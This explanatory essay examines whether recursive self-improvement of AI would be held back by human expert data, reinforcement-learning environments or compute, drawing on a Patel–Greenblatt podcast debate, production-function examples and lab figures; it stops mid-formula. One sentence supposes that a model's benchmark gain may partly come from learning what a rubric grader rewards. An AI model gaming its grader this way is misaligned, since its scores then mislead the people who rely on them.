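# Is recursive self-improvement limited by human expert data or by reinforcement-learning environments?

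## The question and the training process behind it

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. In the August 2026 episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Greenblatt debated how fast such a loop could run and what might hold it back. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety and security.

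Patel came to the conversation sceptical of recursive self-improvement. He had long thought it would run short of computing power and of human expert data, which he believed underlies most of today's progress. He pointed out that AI companies have paid for a data industry on the order of ten billion dollars that records how specialists in coding, law and other fields do their work. On his view, even a company that can run a million copies of an AI researcher still needs the judgement of human experts such as lawyers to train its next model. Greenblatt thought expert data mattered less. He thought the biggest improvement since 2024 was in the companies' knowledge of which practice environments to build for their models, along with their use of AI labour to build them.

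Greenblatt's central estimate was that once AIs roughly match the top human experts at AI research, four or five years of progress at the recent pace would fit into a single year. He compared five years to the distance between GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models in mid-2026. (Patel counts that distance as six years.) The stock of chips would not grow by nearly five years' worth in that single year, so better methods would have to make up the difference. Greenblatt put GPT-3's training at about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and Mythos's at a little over a thousand times more. He estimated that today's methods, using the same amount of computation as GPT-3, would produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. By this kind of estimate, five years of overall progress with a fixed amount of computation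 would take very roughly eight years' worth of algorithmic progress.

Greenblatt expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that outperforms people at every job around 2033. These dates are medians for each event taken separately. If AI research were fully automated, he would expect the second milestone within about a year.

Patel thought Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case that this kind of speedup is plausible", but he still doubted that skill gained on tasks with checkable answers would carry over to tasks such as persuading a president or making Google more profitable. He called this an empirical question.

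### The loop, step by step

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back at least to 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion". AI companies now use their own models in research, so it is possible to say which jobs the models would have to take over. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, sorts those jobs by the two roles that drive research at most of the leading companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, look for bugs, build simulation environments and collect datasets.

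In a closed loop, AI does all of this. Many copies of the current model propose changes to the way the company trains its models, test them on small models and keep the ones that help. They also prepare the material for the next large training run and decide what goes into it. The run produces a better model, and copies of that model take over the research. Progress speeds up from round to round only if the models' growing research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements once the easy ones are gone. Forecasters call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion when most of it comes from better algorithms and data while the stock of computing hardware grows slowly.

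A training run requires computation and something for the model to learn from, although Good's phrase suggests that intelligence is enough. Patel and Greenblatt disagree mainly about where the things the model learns from come from. Their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how companies train a model.

### Where people enter the training of a model

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers with arbitrary values. Training adjusts them in several stages, and people contribute something different at each stage.

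Pre-training comes first and uses the most text. The model is trained to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, and it picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. Most of the human contribution is incidental, because the people who wrote the text were writing for other people. Engineers decide which text to keep, and Greenblatt credits this filtering, far more than paid writing by experts, for the better quality of pre-training data since 2019.

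In mid-training, the model keeps learning to predict text, but from a smaller and richer mix of data. Companies favour code, mathematics, long documents and other material close to the work they want the model to do. People choose the data and commission some of it, and models write or rewrite some of it.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good work. An example may be a question with a strong answer, or a trajectory, which is a step-by-step record of a person or model carrying out a task. Human experts contribute most directly at this stage. According to *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might arrive, OpenAI's "Project Mercury" reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. A capable model can also write demonstrations,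 and the company then keeps those that pass some check.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by practice instead of imitation. It attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The model doesn't need to be shown a solution, but someone still has to choose the task, build the environment the model works in and decide what counts as success. For a programming task, the grader can be a set of automatic tests. For an essay or a legal memo, it may be a person who compares two versions, or a second model that applies a rubric, a scoring guide written by a person.

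Toner and colleagues report that companies already use models as judges on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, work that once required human judgement. So people's share of the labour can change even at the stages where they still matter most.

### Two inputs that overlap

Human expert data is training material that records specialists' judgement, such as worked demonstrations, ratings of a model's output, rubrics and task designs. For example, a tax lawyer might annotate her solution to a difficult case or list the mistakes that should lower a score.

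A reinforcement-learning (RL) environment consists of a setting in which a model can act, tasks for it to attempt, and graders that score the results. A simple coding environment might contain a copy of a software project with a bug in it, a command line the model can use, and hidden tests that pass only when the bug is fixed.

Experts build many of these environments, so the two answers to the question overlap. The tax lawyer's list of mistakes could serve as the grader in an environment. Patel himself named environments as one way companies write down expert judgement. Forethought notes that data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed specialists, who produce both demonstrations and environments. If every useful environment took a scarce specialist a week to build, a shortage of environments would amount to a shortage of experts.

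There are signs that the expert time needed per environment can fall. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments, far more than he could have made alone. This is an anecdote, and the account doesn't include how good the environments were or how much the next model learned from them. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the supply of environments rises and falls with the supply of experts.

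### What can run short, and when

"Not enough data" can mean several things. Forethought, which credits the scheme to Herbie Bradley, distinguishes quantity, quality and coverage.

A company short on quantity needs more of the kind of data it already has, such as another ten thousand coding environments as difficult as its existing ones. A company short on quality has data for the right skill, but at too low a standard. It may have plenty of environments that ask for a small bug fix and few that would stretch a senior engineer, or its collection of code may contain too much bad code. A company short on coverage has no data at all for some knowledge or skills. It might own millions of finished programs and have no record of how an engineer traced a fault through a training run spread over thousands of chips.

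More data of a kind that already exists is the easiest of these to produce, since the existing samples show what to make. A gap in coverage is harder to fill, because the people who have the skill may never have written it down. AI research has such a gap. Forethought observes that coding data is abundant, while data that demonstrates good research taste is much scarcer. Research taste is the ability to judge, before seeing results, which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

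The timing of the shortage also matters, because a shortage before AI research is automated would delay the start of the loop. Forethought finds this plausible, and thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, quotes a stronger view from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI. He says the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because an AI needs data to master researching new models.

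Forethought defines the start of the loop as the point at which an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers, if those researchers used no AI developed after 2020. People and AIs together would then achieve much more than people alone, perhaps ten times as much. A shortage during this period would make the loop take longer. One reason to expect a shortage is that models would be nearing the human-quality ceiling, which is roughly the best data obtainable from experts or from things people have built.

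Later, when AI spreads to other work, a system that excels at AI research may know little about how a particular chip factory or ministry runs. Toner and colleagues call the missing information "last-mile" data and point out that AI companies are much better placed to collect data on their own research than on other sectors. Patel's objection could therefore hold for the rest of the economy even if it fails for the self-improvement loop. His examples, which include running a chip plant and getting a bill through Congress, mostly concern that later period.

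Two properties of a learner determine how much a shortage of expert data or environments limits it. The first is sample efficiency, or how little data it needs to acquire a skill. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while the self-driving company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more. A more sample-efficient learner needs fewer examples of each job. The second is transfer, which occurs when training on some tasks improves performance on others, as when a model practises programming and becomes better at mathematical proofs. Wider transfer reduces the number of jobs for which the learner needs examples. Current AI is weaker than people on both counts. Forethought suspects that these are the same weakness, since in both cases the model does badly where data is scarce.

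### How much AI research AI does now

The newest figures come from the laboratories themselves, which also chose what to measure. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, reports that the company's agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents. Success also varied by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79%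 of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluation, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, made an outside assessment after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. It estimated that the company's scores on standard tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Readers cannot check that judgement themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI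 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which is well below METR's estimate.

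## What it means for an input to be a bottleneck

Even if AI already speeds up AI research, something may still stop the speed-up from compounding. Patel suspects expert data is the bottleneck. But calling an input a bottleneck can mean at least three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

A bakery can't make bread without flour, but a little more flour isn't always what would help it most. If the storeroom is full and customers are queueing, the bakery gains more from a second oven than from another sack of flour. Having only one oven also caps output, because no amount of any other input, even a hundred more bakers, would let the bakery bake more than that oven holds.

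Expert data could resemble the flour or the oven. A cap on output matters most for a software intelligence explosion, because AI labour would multiply within months while some other inputs grew slowly. If one of those slow inputs set a cap, most of the new labour would add nothing.

### A worked example

Whether a scarce input caps output depends on how well other inputs can stand in for it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build their account of bottlenecks on this idea. A common way to write it down is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. For compute C and data D, it is

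Y = (a·C^r + b·D^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

Here Y is output, which stands for research progress, and the weights a and b add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other. When s is near zero, the company has to use the inputs in nearly fixed proportions. When s is above 1, it could make progress with either input alone.

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any laboratory. Suppose that s is 0.5, compute has a weight of 0.9 and data has a weight of 0.1. Then r is −1, and the formula becomes

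Y = 1 / (0.9/C + 0.1/D)

If we measure compute and data as multiples of today's amounts, both equal 1 today, and so does output. If the company loses three quarters of its data, output falls to 1/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.77. If it keeps only a hundredth of its data, output falls to 1/(0.9 + 10), or about 0.09. With unlimited compute and no new data, the first term vanishes and output reaches its limit of 10.

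So data is necessary in this example, and its scarcity caps output, but a small increase in compute would help much more than a small increase in data. Doubling the data raises output by about 5%, while doubling the compute raises it by about 82%.

The results change a great deal with s. The table keeps the same weights and the same starting point and varies only the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with a quarter of the data | Output with a hundredth of the data | Output with unlimited compute and today's data |
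|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.63 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 1, the company still can't produce anything without data, but enough compute can make up for any partial shortage. At an elasticity of 2, it could lose all its data and keep 81% of its output.

### The argument over spending

On the Dwarkesh podcast, Patel cited Google's talks with Mechanize, a startup that builds coding environments, as evidence of how much laboratories value good expert data. Greenblatt guessed that laboratories spend 10 or 20 dollars on compute for every dollar on data. He argued that if large spending shows what drives progress, then the driver is compute or hiring staff. Patel replied that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would halt at once without it.

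Greenblatt's ratio does help estimate the effect of small changes. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. At 10 to 1, data accounts for about an eleventh of combined spending, so 1% more data would raise output by about 0.09%. At 20 to 1, the gain would be about 0.05%. The weight of 0.1 in the example corresponds to a ratio of 9 to 1, just outside Greenblatt's range.

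But the ratio doesn't show how much output falls when an input nearly disappears. Every row of the table starts from the same 9-to-1 split, yet with a hundredth of the data, output ranges from 0.02 to 0.83. If oil, for example, has a weight of 0.015 and an elasticity of 0.5, an economy that loses three quarters of its oil loses about 4% of its output, and one that loses all its oil produces nothing. A sudden loss would reduce output more, because people need time to find substitutes.

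Greenblatt also claimed that removing roughly the last two doublings of expert data would not make a huge difference. That would leave a quarter of the data, which in the example lowers output to 0.77. The company could make up the loss with 50% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and at that pace it grows by 50% in three or four months.

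After a deeper cut, to a tenth of its data, the company would need unlimited compute to return to its original output, and with a hundredth, no amount of compute would raise output above 0.1. Patel had this kind of loss in mind when he said it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at coding in 2022 without human experts. He and Greenblatt can both be right, because Greenblatt was talking about losing some of the data and Patel about losing nearly all of it.

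In a self-improvement loop, the other inputs could outgrow data. If compute in the example grows ninefold while data stays the same, the effect of 1% more data rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If compute grows a hundredfold, the effect rises to about 0.9%. So an input that hardly matters today can become the limit later. Greenblatt would answer that data won't stay the same, because AI can help make more of it. Better methods may also get more out of the same data. Cunningham and colleagues credit Ho and colleagues (2024) with the argument that most algorithmic progress has worked this way, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck.

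### What companies pay for data

There is too little public data to check Greenblatt's ratio. Barber and Denain cite two figures in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A projection put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at around $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure.

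The larger figure is 19 times the smaller. This ratio gives Greenblatt only limited support, because the figures belong to two different companies and the smaller figure was a plan under discussion. That plan also covered only environments, so written demonstrations and other expert data would add to the total. Barber and Denain conclude only that compute spending would still be far larger than spending on environments after allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

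The split also depends on the stage of training. Mechanize estimates that a company spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning, and Barber and Denain found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. On those figures, tasks make up between 8% and 45% of the combined cost of tasks and compute at that stage. Mechanize has an interest in this comparison, since it suggests that a cheap, bad task wastes expensive computing time.

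Spending on outside suppliers wouldn't separate Patel's input from Greenblatt's either, because companies such as Mercor and Turing sell both. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that contracts for environments often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there were very few estimates of what laboratories spend on data, and suggested building partial ones from the accounts of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

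The most conspicuous recent price comes from Google's proposed deal with Mechanize. According to PYMNTS's *Google Eyes $1.5 Billion Mechanize Deal to Enhance AI Coding*, Business Insider reported on 5 August 2026 that Google was in talks to hire some of the startup's staff and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, in an arrangement worth over $1.5 billion. In April, Mechanize had announced a funding round that valued it at $500 million. The day after the report, Patel put the price of the deal higher, at "close to $2 billion". He is an investor in Mechanize, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), so he had a financial interest in the company he was using as evidence.

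The headline sum, which was not a purchase price, could cover licence fees, salaries and payments to founders and investors, with a smaller Mechanize carrying on independently, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*. Google has since completed the deal, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report of 12 September that relays Business Insider. Mechanize's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu lists himself as a member of Google DeepMind since August, and more than ten engineers reportedly moved with him. Mechanize continues under another chief executive. IT之家 describes the financial terms as public but gives only the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks, so the final price remains unconfirmed.

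If Google paid anything close to that, it put a very high value on the skill of a few dozen people. Patel can count this as evidence that expert judgement is scarce, but it fits Greenblatt's view at least as well, because these people's expertise is in knowing which coding environments to build and how to grade them. The price is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because Google was behind its rivals in coding and may have been willing to pay far more than the average laboratory to catch up.

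### What would have to be measured

Nobody can estimate the elasticity of substitution from a single year's spending, but a laboratory could estimate it by training otherwise identical models on all, a quarter, a tenth and a hundredth of its expert data, then repeating each run with more compute. The elasticity would be high if extra compute made up for the missing data every time, and low, as in the example, if it made up for only the cut to a quarter. The laboratory would have to test demonstrations and environments separately, because their elasticities could differ.

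It would also have to test different kinds of work, because the formula reduces all data to one number, D, which hides gaps in coverage.

An easier method is to track spending over several years. When the elasticity is below 1 and compute grows faster than data, a cost-minimising company spends a rising share of its budget on data. A falling share would suggest that compute replaces data fairly well. This method only works if laboratories can buy as much data as they want at the going price, which there is some reason to doubt. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only thing holding back revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks to the required standard. Patel likewise thought that laboratories spend so much on compute partly because it is easier to scale up than data. If he is right, data's share of spending understates its value.

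### Compute as the third candidate

Even with plenty of data, the loop could run short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues separate three uses of compute. Training compute produces the model. Experimental compute tests ideas for better methods. Inference compute runs the AI systems doing the research, which therefore compete with their own experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Experiments also use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

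The main question is whether research labour can replace experiments. For example, a company could get a million times as many researchers but no more experimental compute. If the production function gives the two inputs equal weight, research output rises a thousandfold with an elasticity of substitution of 1, but doesn't quite double with an elasticity of 0.5.

No good estimate of the real value exists. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The group would like laboratories to randomise how much labour and compute teams receive, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

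On the Dwarkesh podcast, Patel made the case for compute by asking why getting language models to reason took so much more computing power, when many researchers were already trying in 2022. Greenblatt thought a good team could probably have got interesting results in mathematics from GPT-3 if it had scaled up the training and got the details right. He said researchers lose much of their time to bugs and poorly chosen settings, and a large compute budget lets them get results despite these mistakes. More and better labour would therefore reduce the number of experiments needed, because fewer would fail.

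This makes partial replacement plausible. It doesn't show that labour would keep helping if it grew a millionfold, since more labour can't remove errors from an experiment that already runs without them. Greenblatt says that experiments close to the full size of a frontier model have been important. He also thinks companies have kept their models smaller than they might have, partly so that they can train more of them and learn faster. If so, they are already giving up some performance to run more experiments. Some improvements in method may also help only at large scale, which would make small experiments a poor guide to them.

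AI could also speed up one part of research but not another, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose overall efficiency depends on the total compute used by two components, and AI improves only one of them. Progress is fast at first, then stalls as the other component comes to account for nearly all the compute. A real acceleration in 2026 or 2027 could therefore be either such a spurt or the start of a self-sustaining loop.

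The group also made a rough estimate of whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself with no further growth in human labour or training compute. They multiply three quantities, and the product must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.
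- The response of research effort to capability is the unknown. It must be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey published in 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold boost to their productivity from Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, a little over half the required strength. The group thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but it also thinks the return per point has been rising.

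This result is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, with research effort still tripling, the requirement falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But the hundredfold rise at OpenAI suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would push the requirement back up.

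The estimate also leaves out any shortage of data, so it can't show whether Patel or Greenblatt is right. Cunningham and colleagues do list the fact that capabilities depend on data among the best evidence against acceleration. But they add that the supply of post-training data may respond more readily to demand, and that AI systems could help design future environments.

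## Human expert data and the case that it limits progress

The forms of human expert data differ in how much of an expert's judgement they capture. A demonstration shows good work, but not always the steps that led to it. A preference rating records which of two answers the expert thinks is better, but not why. A correction marks the mistakes in a model's attempt or rewrites the part that went wrong. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain and how much each item counts. Recorded work is a log of someone doing an ordinary job, such as a video of their screen, which can capture habits the person would never think to explain.

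A rubric can produce training scores for work that has no single right answer, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) showed in medicine and science. In a simple version, a second model judges which items an answer satisfies, and the score is

score = weight of the items satisfied / total weight

Suppose a doctor writes a rubric that gives five points for the right diagnosis, three for warning of a dangerous drug interaction and two for clear wording. An answer that lacks only the warning gets seven of the ten points, a score of 0.7. The judge can apply this one rubric to thousands of attempts.

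### A banker's spreadsheet

OpenAI's Project Mercury had more than 100 former investment bankers in October 2025 and paid $150 an hour, according to *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025). Applicants talked to a chatbot for about 20 minutes, then took a test on financial statements and another on building financial models, the spreadsheets bankers use to forecast how a deal would turn out.

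A contractor might choose a company's initial public offering as the subject of her task. She writes a request in plain words, much as a manager would for a junior analyst, and then builds the financial model in Excel that answers it. She follows the industry's formatting conventions, including those for margins and italicized percentages. After she fixes the problems a reviewer points out, the work goes into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI expects each contractor to produce one financial model a week.

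OpenAI said only that it uses experts "to improve and evaluate" its models, but the request and the workbook together could serve as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. The request alone could become a reinforcement-learning task, with a rubric based on the reviewer's comments. However, the workbook doesn't show what the banker tried first or why she rejected an assumption, which Forethought counts as a gap in coverage.

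A hundred bankers working at this pace produce about 5,000 workbooks a year.

### From crowd workers to specialists

Training data used to come from cheaper labour, says Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data supplier Mercor, in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Around 2020, crowd workers wrote sample answers or chose between a model's responses, and their work helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. By 2024, AI laboratories were moving towards software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers.

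The reason is that models had learned most of what an untrained person can judge. Almost anyone can pick the nicer of two birthday poems, but few people can tell which of two database designs will fail under heavy use. In *Sweatshop data is over*, an essay for Mechanize, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that the bottleneck is now experts' tacit knowledge, or skill they may be unable to put into words. They think occasional contract work isn't enough, even from skilled people, and want specialists to spend months designing training for a single job. Mechanize and Mercor both sell what they describe as scarce, so their accounts are better evidence of what laboratories buy than of what laboratories need.

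### Patel's argument

Patel has made his case in two essays and on the podcast. It comes to roughly this:

1. Models became good at the kinds of work for which companies paid experts to record their judgement.
2. Much of that judgement is tacit, and few people have it.
3. A company can copy an AI researcher a million times, but it can't copy the experts.
4. So a fast-growing population of AI researchers would run short of the judgement needed to train its successors.

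Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own, but in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that practice works only if the model already has some chance of success. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a task, 16 attempts will include a success only 1.6% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁶). If demonstrations raise its chance to 5%, that figure rises to 56%. Foody similarly looks for tasks that a model usually fails but solves once or twice in 16 tries.

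Patel thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and he points to job listings for people who will turn old documents into polished Word files. He gives no count to support the figure. His point about practice also weakens as models improve, because a strong model will sometimes succeed at tasks nobody has demonstrated to it.

In Patel's thought experiment, someone tries to improve GPT-3.5 at coding in 2022 without human experts. On the Dwarkesh podcast, he predicted that a company would face the same difficulty if it tried to turn a future "GPT-8" into a superintelligence without data from the jobs the model is supposed to do.

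Greenblatt proposed a different experiment, in which Mythos 5 would build two post-training pipelines, both with internet access. One would use today's methods and very few experts, and the other would use 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expects the pipeline with few experts to do quite well.

These two guesses start from different models. GPT-3.5 could do little to build or grade hard programming tasks. Mythos can do much more, partly because experts contributed to its training. So Patel could be right that experts were indispensable in 2022, and Greenblatt could be right that a company could manage with far fewer of them now. But Greenblatt noted that, in his version, Mythos might not be able to train anything more capable than itself.

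### What companies' purchases reveal

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel more broadly criticized companies for buying skills one by one, such as how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this is a waste of money if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the practice to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers hand-coded specialists' reasoning.

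Patel also asks why a company about to automate AI research would teach its models to make consultants' slides. He takes this training as a sign that the laboratories expect models to keep generalising badly.

A simpler explanation is that customers will pay for slides now. A company that expected its models to learn on the job by 2029 would still buy banking data in 2026 if the data paid for itself within a year. Patel accepts part of this argument. He agrees that it makes sense to teach common tools once during training, and he notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a company can spread the cost over billions of sessions. The purchases are good evidence that today's models learn inefficiently, but much weaker evidence about how the models of 2030 will learn.

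Another objection, from a commenter on the December essay, is that even if AI needs a thousand times as much data as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it in parallel, find the gaps in their skills and build training to fill them. Together they might learn a job faster than a person. The commenter made an exception for skills like winning a war, which nobody can practise in a thousand places at once.

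### Does skill follow the data?

If Patel's first premise is right, models should improve most where experts have recorded their judgement. Greenblatt doubts that improvement follows expert data so closely. He would bet that randomly chosen tasks from Mythos's training look very different from what its users ask for, and that transfer and a small amount of real-world data compensate for the mismatch. He also struggles to name a field with hard-to-check work in which models haven't improved a great deal since GPT-4.

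OpenAI's test *GDPval* (2025) gives some evidence on work of this kind. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and graded the results without knowing who had done the work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that they rated the best 2025 model's output as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks, although agreement among the graders was limited. Stronger models have come out since. The strongest models tested came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some other sectors.

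So models had become useful at work that no simple program can grade. This supports Greenblatt's argument only if the skill transferred from other training, and laboratories may well have paid for expert data that taught it directly. Foody uses GDPval's list of occupations to illustrate how much of the economy the laboratories' training data has to cover. A high GDPval score in one occupation could therefore reflect expert data from that occupation.

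Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 professional tasks, and the model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that the gains carried over well to GDPval. Patel can cite the large improvement from a modest amount of expert work as evidence for his view, and Greenblatt can cite the transfer for his. The training used about $500,000 of compute, and the tasks would have cost seven times as much at $2,000 each, a price Foody mentions for legal work. But Mercor was advertising its product, and *ShellBench* (2026) notes that a model grades this test using a rubric, so some of the gain could come from learning what such a grader rewards.

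Other experiments on transfer have had mixed results. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained a model on customer-support work in an environment from the data supplier Surge. The model improved by 11.4 percentage points on new tasks of the same kind and by 4.5% to 7.4% on three outside tests. But *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that reinforcement learning in one setting, such as online shopping or a box-pushing puzzle, often made a model worse in others. Transfer seems to depend heavily on what the model trains on, so Greenblatt can't assume it will happen.

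### Can a model stand in for the expert?

Model-written data can often replace ordinary human data. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise emotions in social-media comments. Classifiers trained on model-written comments did about as well as those trained on human ones, and classifiers trained on a small human sample plus model-written comments did nearly as well as those trained on the full human set. The task is narrow and needs no expertise, and is the sort of work crowd workers used to do.

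Models do worse at setting standards for expert work. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges picked the better answer in 1,147 difficult pairs. Their accuracy rose by 27% on average when human-written rubrics replaced model-written ones. Giving the models more computing time to write their rubrics didn't close the gap. If that holds for stronger models, it supports Patel's third premise, because more AI labour of the same quality would not replace the missing judgement.

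*RubricBench* (2026) offers a reason for the gap. One request is for a Java program that translates every possible query from one database language into another. The human rubric focuses on whether this is feasible and whether the logic works, while the model's rubric focuses on the form of the answer and on particular tools. The best automatic method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and it started from broad criteria that people had chosen. Foody, speaking from experience, says Anthropic's Fable might get half of the criteria right when it tries to describe its own mistakes, which is too unreliable for training.

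Better methods can narrow the gap, however. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained models on open-ended writing. Compared with training without rubrics, using rubrics that a model wrote in a single step lowered the writer's score by 0.006. Using rubrics from a two-stage process, which first found criteria and then consolidated them, raised it by 0.091. This fits Greenblatt's view that companies have gained a lot by learning how to build training material. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models wrote more human-like rubrics for health and research questions when they first saw human rubrics for similar questions, so an expert's work on one case can save some of the work on the next.

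Developers can also get more out of demonstrations. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), agents that learned from both demonstrations and the results of their own actions did better than agents that only imitated demonstrations, and they often kept that lead after reinforcement learning.

None of these experiments trains the same model on expert, crowd and model-written data at equal cost. Without that comparison, the rubric results are the best evidence for Patel's view, but they are more about how well models grade than how well they learn.

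### Experts' hours and unwritten knowledge

Patel's second premise combines two kinds of scarcity. Sometimes experts could write down what a model needs but don't have the time. In other cases nobody has written the knowledge down, and perhaps nobody could.

AI developers can usually buy more hours of expert work. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. That is a tiny fraction of the world's lawyers, doctors and engineers, so developers could hire many more people from common professions. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Hiring helps much less when only a few dozen people have a skill, as may be true in some parts of AI research.

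Patel's December essay gives a good example of unwritten knowledge. A biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody would build a separate training pipeline for every such task. The biologist might not be able to state her rule, but she could label slides, and a model could learn from the labels. For skills that belong to a single role, Forethought expects AI to shadow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice would.

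A more sample-efficient learner would mainly ease the shortage of expert hours. If it could learn to build financial models from ten good workbooks instead of 5,000, Project Mercury would need ten weeks of a banker's time instead of 5,000 weeks.

Patel argues that larger models alone won't bring such a change. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens, or word fragments, by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He then uses a formula from the 2022 Chinchilla paper on how a model's prediction error falls with size and data:

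error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

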